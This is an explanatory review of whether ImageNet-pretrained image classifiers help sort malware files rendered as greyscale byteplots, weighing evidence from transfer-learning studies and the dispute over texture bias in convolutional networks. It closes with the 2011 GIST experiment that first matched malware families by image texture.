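# ImageNet pretraining for images that are not photographs: texture bias and transfer to rendered binary data

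## ImageNet pretraining and the rendering of program files as images

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image-recognition programs. The commonly used version dates from a 2012 competition and has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, such as tabby cats and traffic lights. Pretraining means training a neural network on a large collection before using it on another task, which usually has far fewer labelled examples. Researchers have applied networks pretrained on ImageNet to medical scans, sound recordings drawn as pictures and program files drawn as greyscale images.

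Security researchers sort malware (software written to do harm) into families of related programs. Since 2011, many have done this by rendering each file as an image and running an image classifier on it, often with very high accuracy. A common explanation is that networks pretrained on ImageNet are good at recognizing texture, meaning the repeated local patterns and fine detail that remain after rearranging the parts of an image, and that malware images consist of texture.

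### Filters and starting weights

Most of these networks are convolutional. Their basic part is the filter, a small grid of numbers, often three by three. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the number on top of it, adds up the products and moves to the next patch. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives zero on an even surface and a large number where a dark area meets a brighter one to its right. Applied across the whole image, it produces a map of where such edges occur. The next layer's filters work on these maps, so they can pick out larger and more complicated patterns, and the last layer turns the result into one score per class.

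The numbers in the filters are called weights, and training sets their values. With a random start (also called training from scratch), the weights begin as random numbers. After each batch of labelled images, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and continues to train some or all of them on the new task.

A third option is to leave the pretrained weights unchanged and train a separate classifier on the network's outputs, which are called frozen features. Lokhande, Di Troia and colleagues (2026), in *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification*, do this with ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They remove its final layer, pass each malware image through the remaining layers, and train an ordinary classifier on the 2,048 numbers that come out.

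Pretraining on ImageNet is attractive because malware collections are small. Malimg, a standard benchmark, has 9,339 images in 25 families according to Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, making it about 137 times smaller than ImageNet. ResNet50 has some 25 million weights, enough to memorise a set of that size without learning anything that holds for new files. Malware families also vary greatly in size. In their survey of more than 100 papers, *Security Through the Eyes of AI* (2025), Brosolo, Conti and colleagues give the example of BIG2015, a collection from a Microsoft contest, where one family has 2,942 samples and another has 42. They consider transfer particularly useful for limited or unbalanced data. Li, Kundu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Security*, also name scarce data as a motive, but they warn that ImageNet models can carry redundant features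 that don't significantly benefit the new task.

### Which layers carry over

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) is the standard reference on what transfers from a pretrained network. It starts from the observation that networks trained on photographs nearly always learn similar first layers, whatever the task. Some of the filters are blobs of colour, and others are Gabor filters, which are small patches of parallel stripes at one angle and spacing. The last layer is specific to the task because each of its outputs stands for one class, so the features must change from general to specific somewhere in between.

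To find out where, they split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If this hybrid performs as well as a network trained entirely on B, the copied layers contain nothing specific to A. The hybrid's accuracy almost exactly matched that network's with one or two copied layers, was slightly lower with three, and fell further with four to seven.

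Part of that loss comes from separating layers that had adjusted to each other during training, not from the change of task. As a control, the same team copied the lower layers of network B and retrained new upper layers on B again. Accuracy still fell when the cut came in the middle of the network, because the new layers could not recover the fit. This effect dominates at layers three to five. At layers six and seven, accuracy falls mainly because the features have specialised.

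Frozen features also transfer less well between dissimilar tasks. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other, the loss from freezing transferred layers grew to 25% by the final layer, compared with 8% for random halves. Even these features beat frozen random filters, which gave near-chance accuracy from the third layer on. Frozen random filters are a weaker baseline than a network that starts with random filters and then trains them. Fine-tuning the transferred features removed the loss and gave an average gain of 1.6% over a network trained only on the target half. A control trained for equally long did not show the same gain.

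The result is solid for photographs, but the experiments did not test transfer to any other kind of image. Even the most dissimilar images they compared were photographs, of subjects such as volcanoes and traffic lights. Lokhande and colleagues cite the result as the reason for using frozen ImageNet features on malware, though they acknowledge that photographs differ significantly from malware images. They also take their features from the penultimate layer, near the end of the network, where the 2014 experiments found features to be least general.

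### Speed, final accuracy and the need for data

Pretraining can help a network reach a given accuracy sooner, end up more accurate, or need fewer labelled examples. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, separated these effects on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 training photographs in which a network must find and name the objects. They trained the same detector from ImageNet weights and from a random start, and scored both by average precision, a measure that runs from 0 to 100.

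| COCO training images | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000, short training (180,000 steps) | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 118,000, long training (540,000 steps) | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

ImageNet pretraining makes a detector train faster, but it does not make the final detector better. After 180,000 steps the pretrained network is ahead, because a network that starts from random weights must first learn the edges and textures that the pretrained one already has. Given three times as many steps, the randomly initialized network catches up. Even then it has processed fewer images in total, counting the hundred passes over ImageNet that pretraining typically takes.

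With fewer training images, however, the randomly initialized network falls behind the pretrained one and stays behind, starting somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. He et al. had chosen the training settings to suit the pretrained network, so at 1,000 images they also searched for settings that suited the randomly initialized one. Its score rose from 3.5 to 5.4, still well below the pretrained network's 9.9.

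The COCO results don't give a threshold that applies to Malimg's 9,339 images, because a COCO photograph contains about seven labelled objects and a malware image has only one label. On PASCAL VOC, a detection set with 15,000 training images and 2.3 objects per image, the randomly initialised model never caught up with the pretrained one (77.6 against 82.7). The researchers suspect that having fewer objects per image has a similar effect to having fewer images. If so, pretraining should raise final accuracy on Malimg. However, the experiment used photographs for both pretraining and the target task, and finding objects in a street scene is very different from telling 25 malware families apart.

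### From bytes to network input

The method of rendering files as images dates to *Malware Images*, a 2011 paper by Lakshmanan Nataraj with Karthikeyan, Jacob and Manjunath. They noticed that images within many malware families look very similar "in layout and texture". Each byte in a file is a number from 0 to 255, so it can become one grey pixel, with 0 as black and 255 as white. For example, the byte 0x41, which is hexadecimal for 65, becomes a dark grey pixel. The pixels, laid out row by row, form a byteplot.

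Rendering a file as an image requires choosing a row width. Chen (2018), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Static Malware Classification*, follows the 2011 work and sets the width by file size: 128 pixels for files of 30 to 60 kB, 256 for 60 to 100 kB, and so on up to 2,048. Other pipelines use one width for every file. At a fixed width of 256, a 50,000-byte file fills 195 rows and leaves 80 bytes over, which the software either drops or pads with 176 zeros to make a 196th row. Under Chen's rule, the same file would be 128 pixels wide and, with padding, 391 rows tall.

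The choice of width affects how the image looks. Suppose part of the file is a table of 20-byte entries. At width 256, each row starts 16 bytes further into the 20-byte cycle than the row above, so the entries form diagonal stripes. At width 128, the stripes have a different slope. If the entries were 16 bytes long, the stripes would be vertical at both widths.

ImageNet networks commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels. The software therefore shrinks the 256 columns to 224 and stretches the 195 rows to 224, usually by averaging neighbouring pixels, so a pixel no longer represents exactly one byte. This distorts the 50,000-byte file only slightly, but in a file of five million bytes each final pixel represents about a hundred bytes. Lokhande and colleagues avoid resizing in their greyscale version by taking only the first 224 × 224 = 50,176 bytes of every file and padding shorter files with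 zeros. The 50,000-byte file fits almost exactly, with 176 zeros added at the end, but the five-million-byte file loses 99% of its contents.

Photographs have three colour channels and byteplots have one, so the software copies each grey value into red, green and blue. A value of 65 becomes (65, 65, 65). The copies add no information. A filter that contrasts red with green gives almost the same output everywhere, so the colour-blob filters in the pretrained first layer are of no use.

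The last step is normalisation, usually done the same way as for the photographs in pretraining. The software divides each value by 255, subtracts ImageNet's average for that channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by the channel's standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). If resizing has not blended it with its neighbours, the byte 0x41 enters the network as −1.00, −0.90 and −0.67 in the three channels.

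Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related in both directions, but in a byteplot only horizontal neighbours are adjacent in the file. At width 256, a three-by-three filter centred on byte 1,000 covers bytes 999 to 1,001, bytes 743 to 745 in the row above and bytes 1,255 to 1,257 in the row below, and these three groups may be unrelated. *A Comprehensive Study on Learning-Based PE Malware Family Classification Methods* (2021) objects that the image imposes correlations between rows that may be false. Brosolo and colleagues also point out the opposite problem, that a line break separates bytes that were adjacent in the file.

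### The argument from texture

Why, then, should filters from photographs be any use here? The common answer has three steps.

1. Networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture.
2. Malware families differ from one another in the texture of their byteplots.
3. The two kinds of texture are alike enough for the same filters to serve both.

Therefore a network with a pretrained start will classify malware images better than the same network with a random start.

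Authors mostly assert parts of this argument. The most common part is the claim that files of one malware family share similar textures. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) credits the 2011 work with showing this, and adds that transfer from ImageNet works despite the gap between the two kinds of image. Chen returned to the subject in *Understanding the efficacy, reliability and resiliency of computer vision techniques* (2019) and came close to the complete argument: families share textural and structural similarities, ImageNet models contain many learned features, and transfer beats training from scratch. Vhito and colleagues address the step from photographic textures to rendered ones, suggesting that low-level ImageNet features supply "a useful inductive bias" (a helpful leaning towards certain solutions) even when the input is a table of app permissions drawn as an image.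 *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the claim that these models rely on texture.

Even if all three steps hold, the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that the malware collection is too small to teach texture filters to a randomly initialized network. With enough data, such a network can learn them itself, as the COCO detectors did. Better results from a pretrained network also don't necessarily support the argument, because pretrained weights might help for a reason unrelated to texture, such as being better scaled for training than random ones.

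Taylor and BusiReddyGari (July 2026) describe *ThreatVisionAI*, a malware classifier that combines three networks. They agree that malware families have distinctive textures, but they train an 18-layer convolutional network from random weights, arguing that weights optimised for photographs "do not transfer cleanly" to byte patterns. For the system's vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other, they use weights pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, because they expect this to be more reliable than training from scratch on so few images. Both choices may be right, since transformers tend to need more data. But the reported experiments include neither a pretrained version of the convolutional network nor a transformer trained from random weights, so they cannot show whether either choice helped. The convolutional network scored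 97.29% on Malimg and the transformer 95.72%, but the two differ in design and form of input as well as in starting weights.

### What a fair test needs

A test of pretraining must change only the starting weights and keep the architecture and input the same. Chen's comparison on Malimg changes all three. Chen reports 99.25% for a pretrained Inception network on images of 224 by 224 pixels, and 95.28% for a smaller Inception trained from scratch on images of 28 by 28. Chen used the smaller network because the malware set seemed too small to train the large one from scratch. Most of the four-point difference could come from image size, since boosted decision trees, which involve no pretraining, scored 95.37% on the small images and 98.44% on a compressed form of the large ones in the same experiments.

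*Malware Classification Using Transfer Learning* (2021) gets closer. Its comparison network was built separately, but it has 13 convolution layers and five pooling layers, the same as VGG16, one of the pretrained networks the paper uses.

Comparing models with and without pretraining also requires the same division of files into training and test sets, and the test files must play no part in choosing the model. Brosolo and colleagues found that papers divide even the same collection very differently, that some authors use the test set for validation during training and then report that result as final, and that few keep it for the final evaluation alone. Accuracies copied from one paper into another's table are therefore weak evidence about pretraining.

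A randomly initialized model needs its own tuning, especially of the learning rate and the length of training. On COCO, it trailed the pretrained model by 3.5 points with the usual short schedule but matched it with a long one. A paper that uses fine-tuning settings unchanged for random weights therefore mostly measures how quickly each model trains.

Two runs of the same network can differ by chance because the random weights and the order of the images differ. A single run each with and without pretraining is therefore weak evidence when the gap is small, as it is on Malimg. Taylor and BusiReddyGari raise accuracy from 97.91% to 98.01% by adding the transformer to their other two networks, and they describe this as a small but repeatable gain. Their test set has 957 images, so the gain amounts to one more image classified correctly. Drawing a different 957 files could move an accuracy near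 98% by about 0.9 points either way. Vhito and colleagues train the same four architectures with and without pretraining, which is the right design, but they report one accuracy per configuration and no spread over repeated runs.

Frozen random filters are too easy to beat to be a useful baseline for frozen pretrained features. The useful comparison is with another method on the same split, such as a hand-designed texture descriptor or features from a network trained on malware images. *Transfer Learning for Image-Based Malware Classification* (2019) noted that earlier work on malware images seemed to lack direct comparisons with simpler techniques, and compared its pretrained networks with a much simpler method that doesn't use images.

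## The cue-conflict experiment and the dispute over texture bias

The argument from texture starts from the claim that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture, which can mean three things. The networks may classify an image by its texture when its shape indicates a different class. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs may fall when the texture is removed. Or their features may only contain information about texture, whether or not their answers depend on it. Researchers have measured all three, and the results differ enough that two papers with opposite titles can both be largely right.

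### Images with conflicting cues

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested two competing accounts of how convolutional networks recognise objects. In one, the network combines edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In the other, it relies mostly on local texture. They defined texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so a photograph crowded with bottles counts as a bottle texture but a single bottle does not. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

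The first experiments removed one cue at a time. Networks and people recognised greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones, but the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on images reduced to their edges. These failures fit the texture account, but a network trained only on photographs may also fail on an edge drawing because the drawing resembles nothing in its training data.

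The team therefore made images that look more like photographs but contain contradictory evidence. They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until it matches the layout of one picture and the fine-scale statistics of another. The layouts came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. The textures came from another 48 images, three per category. All four networks in the study classified all the source images correctly. Combining them gave 1,280 cue-conflict images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50's top three answers for that image include Indian elephant at 64% and indri, a kind of lemur, at 26%, but no cat.

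Ten people also classified the images. Each image appeared for a fraction of a second, a noise pattern followed, and the person clicked on one of 16 icons. The measure of preference is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape is the number of answers that match the image's shape category and n_texture the number that match its texture category. Answers that match neither drop out of the calculation. So do the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

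People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When ResNet-50 named either the shape or the texture, it chose the texture 78% of the time. Another group of people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and report the texture. The networks' preference for texture was weaker when the researchers filled silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer, so the size of the effect depends partly on how the images are made.

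### Where the preference comes from

A network's architecture does not force it to prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 they trained on it had a shape bias of 81%.

They also tested BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 whose features each cover only a small square of the image. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet has the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On Stylized-ImageNet, the same design reaches only 10%. Small patches are enough to solve much of ImageNet, and training on it does little to make a network use anything larger.

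Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether texture is easier than shape for networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify the same images by shape and, separately, by texture. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as a big H made of little S's. The "shape" and the "texture" are both letters and differ only in size, so neither task is harder in principle. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less training for the large one.

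The cause therefore lies mostly in the training images and in how programmers alter them during training. Programmers usually cut a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it to full size. This often removes an object's outline and leaves its texture. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Randomly changing colours, blurring and adding noise had a similar effect, and combining the changes raised shape bias further. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

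| ResNet-50 training | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + stronger changes, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

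Architecture affected shape bias less than the changes in the table, which shifted it by 43 points in a single network. Across four standard networks with the usual random crops, shape bias ranged from 11.2% to 28.2%, a spread of 17 points. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that transformers use to relate positions in an image, barely changed its shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%).

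Shape bias differed somewhat more between training objectives, but alterations to the training images account for the difference. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. Training with labels on images altered in the same way as SimCLR's gave 40.4%.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

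Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the design of the 2018 experiment. The first is that style transfer copies more than texture. An image of a boat in the style of a chair texture also contains the chairs' colours and recognisable parts of their contours, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to local shape. The second is that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. Networks add up evidence from the whole image, so more pixels support the texture class. The third is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

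*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the first objection by comparing how well many networks recognised each class in silhouettes, edge drawings and cue-conflict images. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, success with a class's texture would be unrelated to success with its silhouette or edges. The two were correlated, which suggests that shape leaks into the texture cue.

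They also found that one cue often overwhelms the other. When they asked people to name the textures in cue-conflict images, agreement between people was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. Many of the textures are hard to identify, which may partly explain why people relied on shape even when told to report texture.

Kim and colleagues also object that the formula hides differences in sensitivity, which is how well a network can use a cue at all. Suppose one network names the correct shape in 8% of images and the correct texture in 2%, while another scores 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, since 8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8. Yet the second network recognises one of the cues in every image, ten times as often as the first.

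For the same reason, shape bias can rise without any improvement in recognising shape. If a network's shape answers stay at 20% while its texture answers fall from 20% to 5%, its shape bias rises from 50% to 80%. Something closer to this may happen with Stylized-ImageNet. In Hermann and colleagues' experiment, however, the share of answers matching shape did rise, more than tripling.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built pairs of images from the same 16 square patches, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it classifies both images correctly. Since the patches are identical, ignoring texture cannot raise the score. Networks trained on stylised images had a much higher shape bias than ordinary ones but did little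 or no better on the pairs. They had apparently learned to ignore texture without getting better at combining parts into a whole.

The choice of permitted answers is a further problem. If a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third for an image, a test that allows only cat and dog records "cat". Kim and colleagues report that, with all of ImageNet's labels available, convolutional networks on average named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With restricted labels, the averages were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with restricted ones.

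The replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images that present shape and texture cues in purer form. For each cue, an image's score is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct class. The network's sensitivity to that cue is the average score over images. For example, a network that ranks the correct class first, second and fourth on three images has a sensitivity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58.

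Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity. A standard ResNet-50 scores 0.77 on the cue-conflict images but 0.49 on the new test, which is almost no preference for either cue. However, Kim and colleagues selected ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Different classes could raise or lower the score. The new test is therefore better evidence that networks can use both cues than that they use them equally.

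### Removing texture or shape from ordinary images

Even a perfect cue-conflict test would measure only which cue a network follows when texture and shape disagree. In an ordinary photograph of an elephant, the skin and the outline both indicate an elephant, and a network that would follow the skin in a conflict might classify the animal just as well from its outline alone.

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for the influence of texture in unaltered photographs. They first ran 362,880 images of pure texture through ImageNet networks and recorded which object classes the networks predicted for each kind of texture. ResNet-50 classified more than 25,000 of these images with nearly full confidence, for instance labelling grids as window screens. They then assigned each ImageNet photograph the texture whose typical predictions were closest to the network's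 predictions for that photograph. Networks were up to 66 percentage points more accurate on photographs with the most common texture for their class than on the others.

That gap probably overstates the effect of texture, because the texture label comes from the network's own output. If a network mistakes a waffle iron for a window screen, the method is likely to label the photograph "grid" rather than "waffled", and the error appears to come from an unusual texture. People who chose among four textures for each photograph agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

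Burgert and colleagues measured how much a network relies on shape, texture and colour by altering photographs to suppress each one and recording how much accuracy the network kept. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. In an image 224 pixels wide, a three-by-three grid has squares of about 75 pixels. Shuffling these destroys an animal's overall outline but leaves an ear or a paw mostly intact. A six-by-six grid has squares of about 37 pixels and breaks up the parts as well, which suppresses what they call local shape. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter. It averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

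They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories. This time the people chose from written labels, not icons. The table gives accuracy on altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
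| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy on images without texture, but only 28% on images without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that this dependence may have looked like texture bias in the cue-conflict experiment. Longer training with more varied alterations of the images reduces the dependence considerably. CLIP, which was trained on photographs with captions, has results closest to those of people.

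Several details weaken the contrast between 80% and 28%. Most of the 800 photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and telling a dog from a car requires less detail than telling two dog breeds apart. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of classes, but the loss from removing texture nearly doubled, from 20% to 38%.

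Shuffling also creates artificial lines where the squares meet. To check the effect of these lines, the team drew the lines from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. With an eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. Breaking up the shape clearly lowers accuracy too, but the lines could account for as much as half the drop.

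The boundary between local shape and texture is also unclear. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as texture although each bottle has a shape, while Burgert and colleagues would count the bottles' contours as local shape. The same problem arises in byteplots, where a table of 20-byte entries produces diagonal stripes. The stripes are texture because they repeat, but each is also a contour that cutting the image into small squares would break. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call structures of this size.

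### Medical and aerial images

Burgert and colleagues applied the same method to medical images and to remote-sensing images, which are photographs of the ground from aircraft and satellites. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on each of five medical and five remote-sensing collections. To compare collections with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on unaltered images as 1. For example, a network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on a ten-class task scores (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5.

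Networks for remote sensing relied on texture more than those for medical images or everyday photographs, and removing texture hurt their performance on all five collections. Many remote-sensing classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are patterns that cover the whole image rather than objects in the middle. Medical networks relied heavily on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Removing texture caused moderate losses on tissue slides and blood cells but little loss on retinas or skin lesions.

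Reliance on texture is therefore not a fixed trait of convolutional networks, since it varies with the training images even when the architecture is the same. The team also repeated the experiment starting from ImageNet weights. After fine-tuning, the remote-sensing networks relied slightly more on shape than those trained from scratch, and in some cases they lost up to 20% less performance when texture or colour was removed. One would expect the opposite if ImageNet pretraining passed on a reliance on texture. The medical results were mixed, and on tissue slides pretraining made the network more sensitive to the loss of texture.

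These experiments did not include byteplots. Aerial photographs are probably the nearest comparison because they also tend to lack a central object, but they are still photographs.

### Comparing blur and distortion at equal damage

Another problem with Burgert and colleagues' comparison is that shuffling does more damage than filtering. In their measurements, a bilateral filter leaves about half of an image's fine-scale variation, while six-by-six shuffling leaves less than a fifth of its edge structure. A larger drop in accuracy after shuffling could mean that the network depends more on shape, or only that shuffling removed more of what identifies the object.

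Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to separate these explanations with what they call the Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI. It estimates how much an alteration blurs the boundaries between categories, without using the networks under test. They divide each image into regions at three scales and describe every region by its contrast at various scales and orientations, using a fixed mathematical formula. From the unaltered images they work out which combinations of these numbers best separate the 16 categories. They then describe altered images by the same combinations and calculate

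J = S_B / S_W.

S_B is the scatter between categories. For each category, one takes the squared distance from the category's average to the average of all images, multiplies it by the number of images in the category, and adds up the results. S_W is the scatter within categories, the sum of squared distances from each image to its own category's average. J is large when categories form tight, well-separated clusters. The index is

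SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_unaltered.

Suppose J is 4 for the original photographs, 3 after a blur and 1 after a strong distortion. The blur has an SDI of 0.25 and the distortion 0.75, so comparing accuracy under the two would be unfair. A fair comparison would use a milder distortion that also lowers J to 3.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. They suppressed shape with grid distortion, which bends the image in various directions without leaving the artificial lines that shuffling does. They varied the strength of both and compared accuracies at similar SDI values for ResNet50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4.

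All five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, which the researchers attribute to the networks depending more on texture than on shape. At equal SDI, both alterations have removed about the same amount of category information by an outside measure, so the extra loss under blur must come from which information the networks use. Distortion moves contours but preserves most of the fine detail. In a representative pair of settings, the distorted images kept 81% of their local variation in brightness and the blurred ones 39%. A network that recognises an elephant largely by its skin can therefore still do so in a distorted photograph, but not in a blurred one.

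The result reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but matching the damage may not be the main reason. At the representative settings, which Jiang and colleagues had not matched for damage, ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur at these settings. Only EfficientNet lost more from distortion, keeping 75% under blur and 73% under distortion. Much of the reversal could therefore come from replacing shuffling with a gentler way of disturbing shape.

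Blur is also less selective than a bilateral filter, because it softens contours along with surfaces. In the same pair of settings, it reduced the agreement between the brightness gradients of the original and altered images to 57%, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may be a loss of shape.

The index is also limited because it treats damage to hand-designed features as damage to category information in general. A different set of features could rank the alterations differently. Jiang and colleagues tried three other measures of separation and found broadly similar trends, but they restrict their conclusion to the alterations, networks, images and features they used. The safest conclusion from both suppression studies is that standard ImageNet networks need fine detail and local contours, and that their order of importance depends on how they are removed.

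### What the features contain

For transfer, the cues that a network's features contain matter more than the cue it follows on photographs. A network's answer depends on its features and on the weights that the last layer gives them. Suppose one feature responds to wrinkled grey skin and another to the outline of a cat, and both have the value 1 for the image of a cat with elephant skin. If the last layer multiplies the skin feature by 3 to get the elephant score and the outline feature by 1 to get the cat score, the answer is "elephant". Swapping the two weights changes the answer to "cat" without changing the features.

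Adapting the network to malware requires replacing its last layer. The new layer is trained on malware images, and fine-tuning can also adjust the earlier layers. Both changes can strengthen a feature that had little influence after ImageNet training. A feature preference or reliance measured on photographs depends partly on the old weights, so it may not predict well which features the network will use on malware.

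In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. The features were kept fixed, so they already contained the shape information, but the original last layer had given it less weight. The paper also measured a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on stylised and ordinary photographs and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. That network's shape bias was only 20.5%, although it transfers better to object detection than the standard network.

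Reweighting has limits, however. Training the whole network on Stylized-ImageNet gives a shape bias of 81%, compared with 34% for a new last layer alone, so the features themselves also differ. With few labelled images, a classifier may also learn more easily from the information that is most prominent in the features, so texture bias could still matter indirectly.

Hermann and colleagues measured how well the shape and texture of cue-conflict images can be identified from a network's features. They trained simple classifiers on the frozen features of a late layer to predict either the shape or the texture category. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Classifiers trained on ResNet-50's last convolutional block identified the texture in 80.9% of images and the shape in 66.2%. Those trained on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape more often than the texture (77.9% against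 65.6%), even though AlexNet itself usually classifies these images by texture.

Shape also became harder to read from ResNet-50's features after each feature was averaged over the whole image, which discards information about position. Lokhande and colleagues feed their malware classifiers 2,048 numbers taken after this averaging. Frozen features of this kind are therefore likely to favour texture more than those of a network whose earlier layers can still change.

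Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of each stage of a ResNet-50 represents shape and how much represents texture. They made pairs of images with the same objects in different textures, and pairs with different objects in the same texture. An output carries information about shape if its values for the two images are correlated across pairs of the first kind, and about texture if they are correlated across pairs of the second kind. From these correlations, they estimated that 349 of the 2,048 outputs in the last stage represent shape, 692 represent texture, and the rest represent neither.

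The estimates for the early stages were nearly the same whether the network had trained on ordinary or stylised ImageNet photographs. In the first stage, they were 12.5% for shape and 42.2% for texture in both cases. Clear differences appeared only in the last two stages. In the final stage, texture accounted for 33.8% of outputs after ordinary training and 23.3% after stylised training.

A change in texture bias therefore has the least effect on the layers that Yosinski and colleagues found to be most general. If the benefit of pretraining for malware images comes from early filters, a network with a strong shape bias could help nearly as much as one with a strong texture bias.

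The first step of the argument from texture therefore holds in a weaker form than usually stated. Features from ImageNet networks contain a great deal of information about photographic textures, whether or not the networks favour texture over shape or rely on it. But the features also contain information about shape, so a pretrained network that does well on malware images may not do so by recognising texture.

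## What makes images of one malware family look alike

The argument from texture also includes the claims that malware families differ in byteplot texture and that this texture is similar enough to that of photographs for the same filters to work on both. The best-known evidence for these claims comes from an experiment that used no neural network.

### Matching byteplots with GIST

In 2011, Nataraj, Karthikeyan and colleagues sorted 9,458 malware files into 25 families with about 98% accuracy. They summarised each byteplot with GIST, a texture descriptor commonly used to sort photographs of scenes into types such as coast, forest and street. GIST passes an image through 20 filters, each responding to stripes of a particular width and angle. It then averages each filter's response within every square of a four-by-four grid, which gives 20 × 16 = 320 numbers. To classify a new file, the program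 finds the known files with the most similar numbers and chooses the family most of them belong to.

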